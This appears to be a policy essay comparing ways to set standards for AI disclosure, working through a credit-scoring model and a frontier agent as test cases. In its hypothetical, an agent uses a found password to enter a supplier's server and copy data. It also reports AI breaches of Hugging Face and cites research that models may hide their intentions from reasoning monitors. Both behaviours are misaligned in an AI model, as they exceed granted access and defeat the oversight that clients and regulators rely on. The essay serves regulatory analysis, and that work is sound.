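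Federal rules could replace some of the state duties. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal law or guidance that is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar arrangement, but the federal standard must also require independent audits. Once a developer chooses this route, failing to meet the federal standard violates the state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding on developers that opt in.

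## How could a standard of adequate disclosure be set?

The best general standard is whether the people who receive information can use it for what they need to do. That is too vague to enforce on its own, so lawmakers also have to decide what records companies must keep, what they must measure and which companies should face the strictest requirements. Five other standards could supply some of this detail, but each works poorly in at least one important kind of case.

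### Two test cases

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples replaces its points formula with a model that combines a thousand decision trees. The lender refuses an applicant who earns €40,000 and has two missed payments on file, one of which belongs to another customer with the same name. If the lender corrected the record, the model would approve her.

In the other case, a software company uses a frontier model as an agent to maintain its clients' computers. While working for one client, the agent finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to a supplier's server and copies some data. Nobody is hurt and the damage is small. The supplier wants to know what the agent copied, the client wants to know whether to keep using the agent, and a regulator wants to know whether the developer should have prevented the breach.

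### Purpose

Under a purpose standard, disclosure is enough when the recipient can do what accountability requires of them, such as contesting a decision or investigating an accident. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) likewise call transparency a means and not an end, and recommend asking who is best placed to use each piece of information.

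Some courts and lawmakers already use a version of this standard. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the Houston school district scored teachers with a secret algorithm. The court found that teachers needed to be able to replicate their scores to check them for errors or challenge them. EU rules on online platforms also base disclosure on what the recipient will do with the information. A platform has to describe the main parameters behind its rankings well enough to help sellers improve how they present their goods, but it need not reveal the algorithm.

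The refused applicant needs to know that the missed payments counted against her and that removing one would reverse the decision. One sentence can tell her this, however many trees the model contains. If she wanted to challenge the rule, she would need more information, such as error rates for different groups.

In the agent's case, the supplier first has to find out whose agent entered its server, and then what the agent copied. The regulator needs to know the agent's instructions, permissions and actions, and the results of the developer's pre-release tests. Neither needs a complete account of the model's internals.

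The weakness of this standard is that people often learn what information they need only after something has gone wrong, when the company may have deleted it. A regulator could then have a right to an explanation but lack the records to reconstruct one. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve and making it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it.

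### Costs and benefits

Beaudouin and colleagues propose choosing a level of explanation in three steps. The organisation first describes the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires and whether people need explanations to operate the system. It then looks at which technical methods are available. Finally, it chooses the explanation with the greatest total benefit to society after subtracting the costs, of which the researchers list seven:

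- designing the explanation
- losing accuracy
- creating and storing records of decisions
- revealing trade secrets
- conflicts with other aims, such as security and privacy
- having to apply the same rule in future cases
- slower innovation.

Some drawbacks of disclosure are easy to overlook. A lender that tells one applicant his job history is too short may feel bound to refuse the next applicant with the same history, even if her circumstances are different. Keeping records can also conflict with privacy. An automated passport gate that deletes its data protects travellers' privacy, but a traveller it wrongly rejects cannot find out why.

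The researchers use money laundering as an example of a large cost. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1% to 2% of world GDP and that existing controls catch less than 1% of them, so even a slightly better detector could be worth a great deal. Some banks have said that the need for explanations is one reason they don't use more accurate models. This argument depends on how much accuracy an understandable model would lose, which is often very little on tabular data.

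Bommasani and colleagues think AI companies can disclose more with little or no added burden, because they already produce much of the information for their own use and their competitors already know some of it. If so, a cost-benefit test would support considerably more disclosure than companies make now. It would not settle how much more companies should disclose once they have made the less burdensome disclosures.

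The larger problem is that comparing total costs and benefits can hide the harm to individuals. Suppose each explanation costs the lender €2, one refusal in 100 results from a wrong record, and a correction is worth €500 to the person affected. The average benefit is €5, which exceeds the cost, so the lender should explain. If only one refusal in 1,000 results from a wrong record, the average benefit falls to €0.50 and the lender should not. An applicant refused because of someone else's missed payment on her file is treated just as badly in both cases.

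Nobody knows how large the costs and benefits are in the agent's case. Beaudouin and colleagues accept that many costs and benefits are hard to quantify and suggest scoring them as low, medium or high. That can work for deciding how long to keep records, but two honest people could give opposite scores to the benefit of preventing a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Materiality

Securities law offers a standard, materiality, that courts have applied for decades. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size.

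The second ruling suits AI risks well. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing €100 million in damage, the expected loss is €100,000 a year. A client who saves €50,000 a year by using the agent would want to know about that risk, even though the accident will probably never happen.

A materiality standard would also cover facts that current laws let developers omit. A client who planned to supervise an agent built on GPT-6 Astra by reading its written reasoning would surely want to know that this reasoning is less informative than the previous model's. A regulator would want to see the central estimate of AI's effect on research speed that Anthropic left out of its public risk report.

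The standard works less well when recipients want different things. Shareholders mostly care about the value of their shares, and a court can look at how the price moved when the truth came out. A system card has no such price. A reasonable applicant might also not care which data broker supplied her payment record, but an applicant whose record is wrong would want to know.

Companies are also the first to judge what is material, and a company that fears a lawsuit may publish everything. The Supreme Court warned in 1976 that too low a threshold for materiality could lead companies to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

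### A limit on error and length

A regulator could instead set a maximum length and a maximum error rate for explanations. The error and length functions in Rao's work on the limits of explanation describe which combinations are possible for a given model.

Suppose the regulator limits the lender's explanation to one page and allows it to be wrong in 2% of cases. If the lender refuses 50,000 people a year, a one-page description of its whole model could be wrong about 1,000 of them. Individual explanations can be much more accurate because the lender can check each one. Before it writes to the applicant, it can run the model on her record with one missed payment removed and confirm that the model approves her. A 2% error rate would be too lenient for explanations that can be checked this way.

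For the agent, a low average error is almost useless. The statement "the agent enters only systems it has permission to use" might be true of 99.99% of jobs but false for 100 in a million, and those 100 are the jobs that suppliers and regulators care about. A limit on the worst error would avoid this problem, but nobody can test every situation an agent might encounter.

An explanation can also satisfy both limits and still be useless. "Your score was below the minimum" is short and always true.

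### A measured floor

Under a measured floor, a developer may release a model only if it reaches a minimum score. For an agent, the score might be the share of its harmful actions that a monitor detects. Unlike the other standards, a measured floor regulates the system itself as well as what people are told about it.

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, writes that California law sets no substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release. Companies don't always set their own, either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

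OpenAI's monitorability metric gives the same score to a monitor that catches 80% of harmful runs and clears 95% of harmless runs as to one that catches 95% and clears 80%, but the first misses four times as many harmful runs. A regulator who cares mainly about missed harm should set a separate minimum detection rate.

The number of cases the developer tests also matters. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 harmful runs, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. To know the rate to within about two percentage points, the developer would need roughly 860 harmful runs, and those runs would have to resemble the harm the agent might do in practice.

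GPT-6 Astra shows how a floor could lead to a questionable decision. If regulators had required each model's reasoning to be at least as informative as its predecessor's, OpenAI could not have released Astra without changing it. Yet Astra was easier than its predecessor to monitor from actions and final outputs alone, partly because of real improvements. Regulators would not take this into account if they set a floor only for reasoning. If they instead set one for how well the best available monitor performs, written reasoning might deteriorate unnoticed.

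A regulator could set a standard for the lender by planting errors in test files and requiring that 90% of the people who read the lender's explanations find them. This would measure whether the explanations work, which few credit rules do. It would still not help an applicant who is among the 10% who miss the errors.

### Duties that rise with capability or risk

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that a company's obligations be proportional to the risk. US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision than smaller ones, and the EU puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users.

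A lawmaker can base the threshold on the developer's size, the cost of building the model, the model's test results or its effects in use. The report advises choosing whichever fits the aim of the law. A threshold based on staff numbers makes sense for protecting startups, and one based on a model's ability to find software flaws makes sense for preventing cyberattacks. Training computation, which current laws use, is at best an indirect measure of such abilities.

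The choice of threshold matters more for the lender than for the agent. The lender's model is tiny and can do only one thing, so the lender would have to disclose almost nothing under any threshold based on capability. But the model helps decide who can buy a home, and the report counts housing among the uses where AI has a high impact on people's lives. Under a threshold based on impact, the lender could have to disclose a great deal. The agent would face heavy duties under either threshold.

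Risk rises gradually, but a threshold imposes duties all at once, so two nearly identical developers on either side of it can have very different duties. A scale on which duties rise with risk doesn't define adequate disclosure. A lawmaker could use it to conclude that an AI agent's developer should disclose more than a small company with a simple chatbot, but not to decide whether "more" means longer reports, better evidence or an outside audit.

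### Where the standards disagree

| Standard | Credit-scoring model | Frontier model as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The corrections or changes that would reverse the refusal | Records of actions for the supplier and regulator, plus test results for the regulator |
| Costs and benefits | A short explanation, but only if mistakes are common or costly enough | Probably detailed records, though the benefit is a guess |
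| Materiality | Whatever could affect a reasonable applicant's decision to dispute or reapply | Known weaknesses that could affect a reasonable client's decision to use it |
| Error and length | One page, almost always correct | No workable limit, because rare failures matter most |
| Measured floor | A minimum share of planted errors that readers find | A minimum share of harmful actions that monitors catch |
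| Rising duties | Few duties if based on capability, many if based on impact | Many duties on either basis |

The purpose standard serves the applicant best because it starts from what she has to do. Under a cost-benefit test she might get no disclosure, and under an error limit her explanation might be one of those the regulator allows to be wrong. A materiality standard would probably help her, since any reasonable applicant would want to know that one correction would get her the loan.

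In the agent's case, the standards differ mainly in when they take effect. Before the agent enters the supplier's server, a measured floor can stop the release and a materiality rule can require a warning to the client. The purpose standard matters mostly afterwards. A regulator therefore has good reason to combine them, using a floor for dangers that people can measure, disclosure to clients for known weaknesses, and preserved records for dangers that nobody foresaw.

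### The evidence against requiring more

All six standards could lead to longer disclosures, and there is a serious argument that this rarely helps. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois that require people, from mortgage lenders to dog breeders, to disclose information. After surveying research on whether such laws work, they conclude that mandated disclosure generally fails and can even do harm by taking the place of better regulation.

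Their explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right information. Companies must interpret the rule, gather the data and present it clearly. People must then read the disclosure, understand it and act on it. If each of these seven steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the process would succeed only 48% of the time. People almost never take some of these steps, such as reading the terms of a contract.

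Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) write in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, replies that they overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

The argument is also narrower than that sentence suggests. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise standard information that a law requires companies to give to ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice. A general notice about automated decisions, which almost nobody will read, fits that description well, but a letter telling one applicant about one wrong record does not. The argument also doesn't cover an auditor whose job is to read a developer's test results.

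Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a different objection in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016), which sets out ten limits of transparency. One is that people may see inside a system without understanding it. Another is that seeing a problem achieves little if nobody can make the company respond. A company can also hide something important by releasing so much material that nobody finds it, and a system may have changed by the time anyone examines it.

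They recommend examining the people and institutions around the software as well as the software's internals. This is good advice for the agent's case, because a perfect explanation of the model's internals might show why it used the password, but not that the client had left the password in an old file, that an engineer had given the agent access to every folder, or that a manager had turned off a warning to save time. An investigator may still need to look inside the model to learn whether it would do the same thing elsewhere.

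### When disclosure changes behaviour

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil accept that many disclosure laws fail but think lawmakers can predict which ones will. In *Full Disclosure* (2007) and earlier work, they found that disclosure works when it becomes part of the routine decisions of both the people who use it and the companies that provide it. Users must find the information when they are about to make a choice, and care enough about it to choose differently. Companies must then notice that users' choices have changed and have a reason to improve.

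Restaurant hygiene grades are one of their best-known examples. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post an A, B or C where customers can see it before they sit down. Customers can understand the grade at a glance and eat elsewhere, and owners notice when they lose business.

The evidence that the grades prevented illness has since weakened. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined this in 2019 with better data, and the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen anyway, and it also fell in nearby counties that had not changed their rules. Fung and colleagues' account of when people use information may still be right, but a disclosure that people use does not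 necessarily make them safer.

Their conditions favour a few kinds of AI disclosure. A refusal letter reaches the applicant when she is deciding what to do next. A business buying an agent could compare detection rates alongside prices on the same form, and the developer would notice losing the sale. But few clients will look for one sentence about monitoring in a long system card, and an applicant with only one willing lender can't go elsewhere, however good the disclosure is. Where people have no choice, a regulator or court has to impose the consequences.

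### When developers optimise for the measure

Once a score affects sales or permission to release a model, developers have a reason to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Restaurant grades had this problem too. In a 2012 study, Ho found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, so the grades gave customers little to compare.

Worse, a floor on monitorability could lead a developer to train its model to produce reasoning that looks safe to a monitor. Bommasani and colleagues cite OpenAI research suggesting that models may learn to hide their intentions if monitoring their written reasoning becomes part of training. The model's monitorability score would then rise while its reasoning became less truthful, leaving the public worse off than with no floor.

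Regulators can make this harder. Auditors can write test cases that developers haven't seen, and developers can report whether they used any monitor's verdicts in training. A regulator can also compare test scores with what happens in use. If a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in tests but most real incidents are discovered through victims' complaints, the tests are probably measuring the wrong thing.

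This comparison needs honest incident reports, which developers can also game by not looking for incidents. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence that compliance is low even where reporting adverse reactions to vaccines is mandatory. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies from some of the consequences if they report early and candidly. A safe harbour should not let a developer escape responsibility for serious negligence by reporting it first.

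### Frameworks and incident reports

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi, Scott Singer and others write that two of the most important choices California has to make as it implements SB 53 are how detailed developers' safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort the information they get about incidents. They expect these early choices to shape how the state manages risk for years.

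The Carnegie writers reason that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, but that waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce this problem by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check these disclosures. The Carnegie writers call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from the California Report.

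On this reasoning, a framework is detailed enough when an official can tell from it whether the company has kept its word and whether its safeguards worked. If the company writes only "We test our agents thoroughly," the official can judge neither. If it writes "Before each release we run 1,000 attempts to make the agent enter a system without permission, and we delay the release if it succeeds more than twice," the official can check whether it did so and has a number to compare with later incidents. The dispute over whether OpenAI's safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex might not have arisen if the framework had included a worked example.

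A framework can also be too detailed. A company that promises to run a particular test may keep running it after the test no longer suits its models, because changing the promise means publishing a justification. The company would do better to commit to a result, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised access, and name the current test in an appendix that it updates.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended that incident reporting start with a narrow list of clearly defined harms, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones, and widen as officials learned more. They also suggested asking for more documents about more serious incidents. The risk of starting narrowly became clear in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott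 Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed his broader original bill.

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and checks that developers have fixed the causes. Officials could manage this if most reports are short. If developers reported 500 near misses a year, spending half an hour reading a one-page form on each would take 250 hours, about six or seven weeks of one person's time. Investigating each for 200 hours would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 people working all year. Officials could read every form and investigate only the worst cases and recurring patterns.

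Under this arrangement, the company would file a short form about the agent that entered the supplier's server and would preserve the agent's records. If three other companies reported agents using old passwords, officials would have a reason to investigate.

The California Report suggested that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory reporting if it tested its model enough before release and published a summary. That now looks unwise. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, so developers need to report on the testing itself.

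Reports from developers will also miss many incidents, because businesses often run agents that the developer of the underlying model cannot observe. Matias and Zhang write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. Bommasani and colleagues recommend voluntary incident reports from users alongside mandatory ones from developers. The supplier in the example could then report the break-in even if the developer never learned of it.

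### Who should set and revise the standard

Under SB 53, companies largely set their own standards. They know the technology best but benefit from lenient rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law also lacks a systematic way to check whether companies comply.

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Companies would have to accept independent testing during training, development and deployment, and report more kinds of incident. The agency consulted four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the recommendations would probably need new legislation. Moses notes that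 California bills ordinarily take effect the following January and that the US Department of Justice has a task force targeting the state's AI laws.

California will also approve independent organisations to audit AI systems under SB 813, with criteria due by 1 May 2027, and a separate law requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. If auditors compete for voluntary business, developers may choose the least demanding one, so the state would have to set a standard that all auditors apply.

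Beaudouin and colleagues describe a way to divide the work between a company and an independent regulator, modelled partly on safety rules for offshore oil rigs. The company lists what could go wrong and argues that its safeguards are sufficient. The regulator looks for gaps and demands improvements. The final version then binds the company, which the regulator can audit and penalize. This uses the company's knowledge without letting it decide what is good enough, but the regulator needs staff who can find what the company left out.

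Such people are scarce, and they move between the two sides. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and another California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. These moves are a reason for regulators to publish their reasoning and to include people who represent borrowers, businesses and others affected by AI, though they don't discredit the experts' advice.

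Whoever sets the standard will have to revise it often. Bommasani and colleagues say that policymakers should be able to change a measure's value or replace the measure entirely. For example, a minimum readability requirement for written reasoning would become useless if developers moved to models that reason without writing. A yearly review would catch slow changes, but a serious incident that nobody was required to report should trigger a review immediately.

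A legislature could write the purposes of disclosure into law, such as letting applicants correct their records and investigators reconstruct accidents, and leave the scores, forms and thresholds to a regulator that can change them within months. The purposes change more slowly than the measures, and people will still need disclosure for them when today's tests are obsolete.
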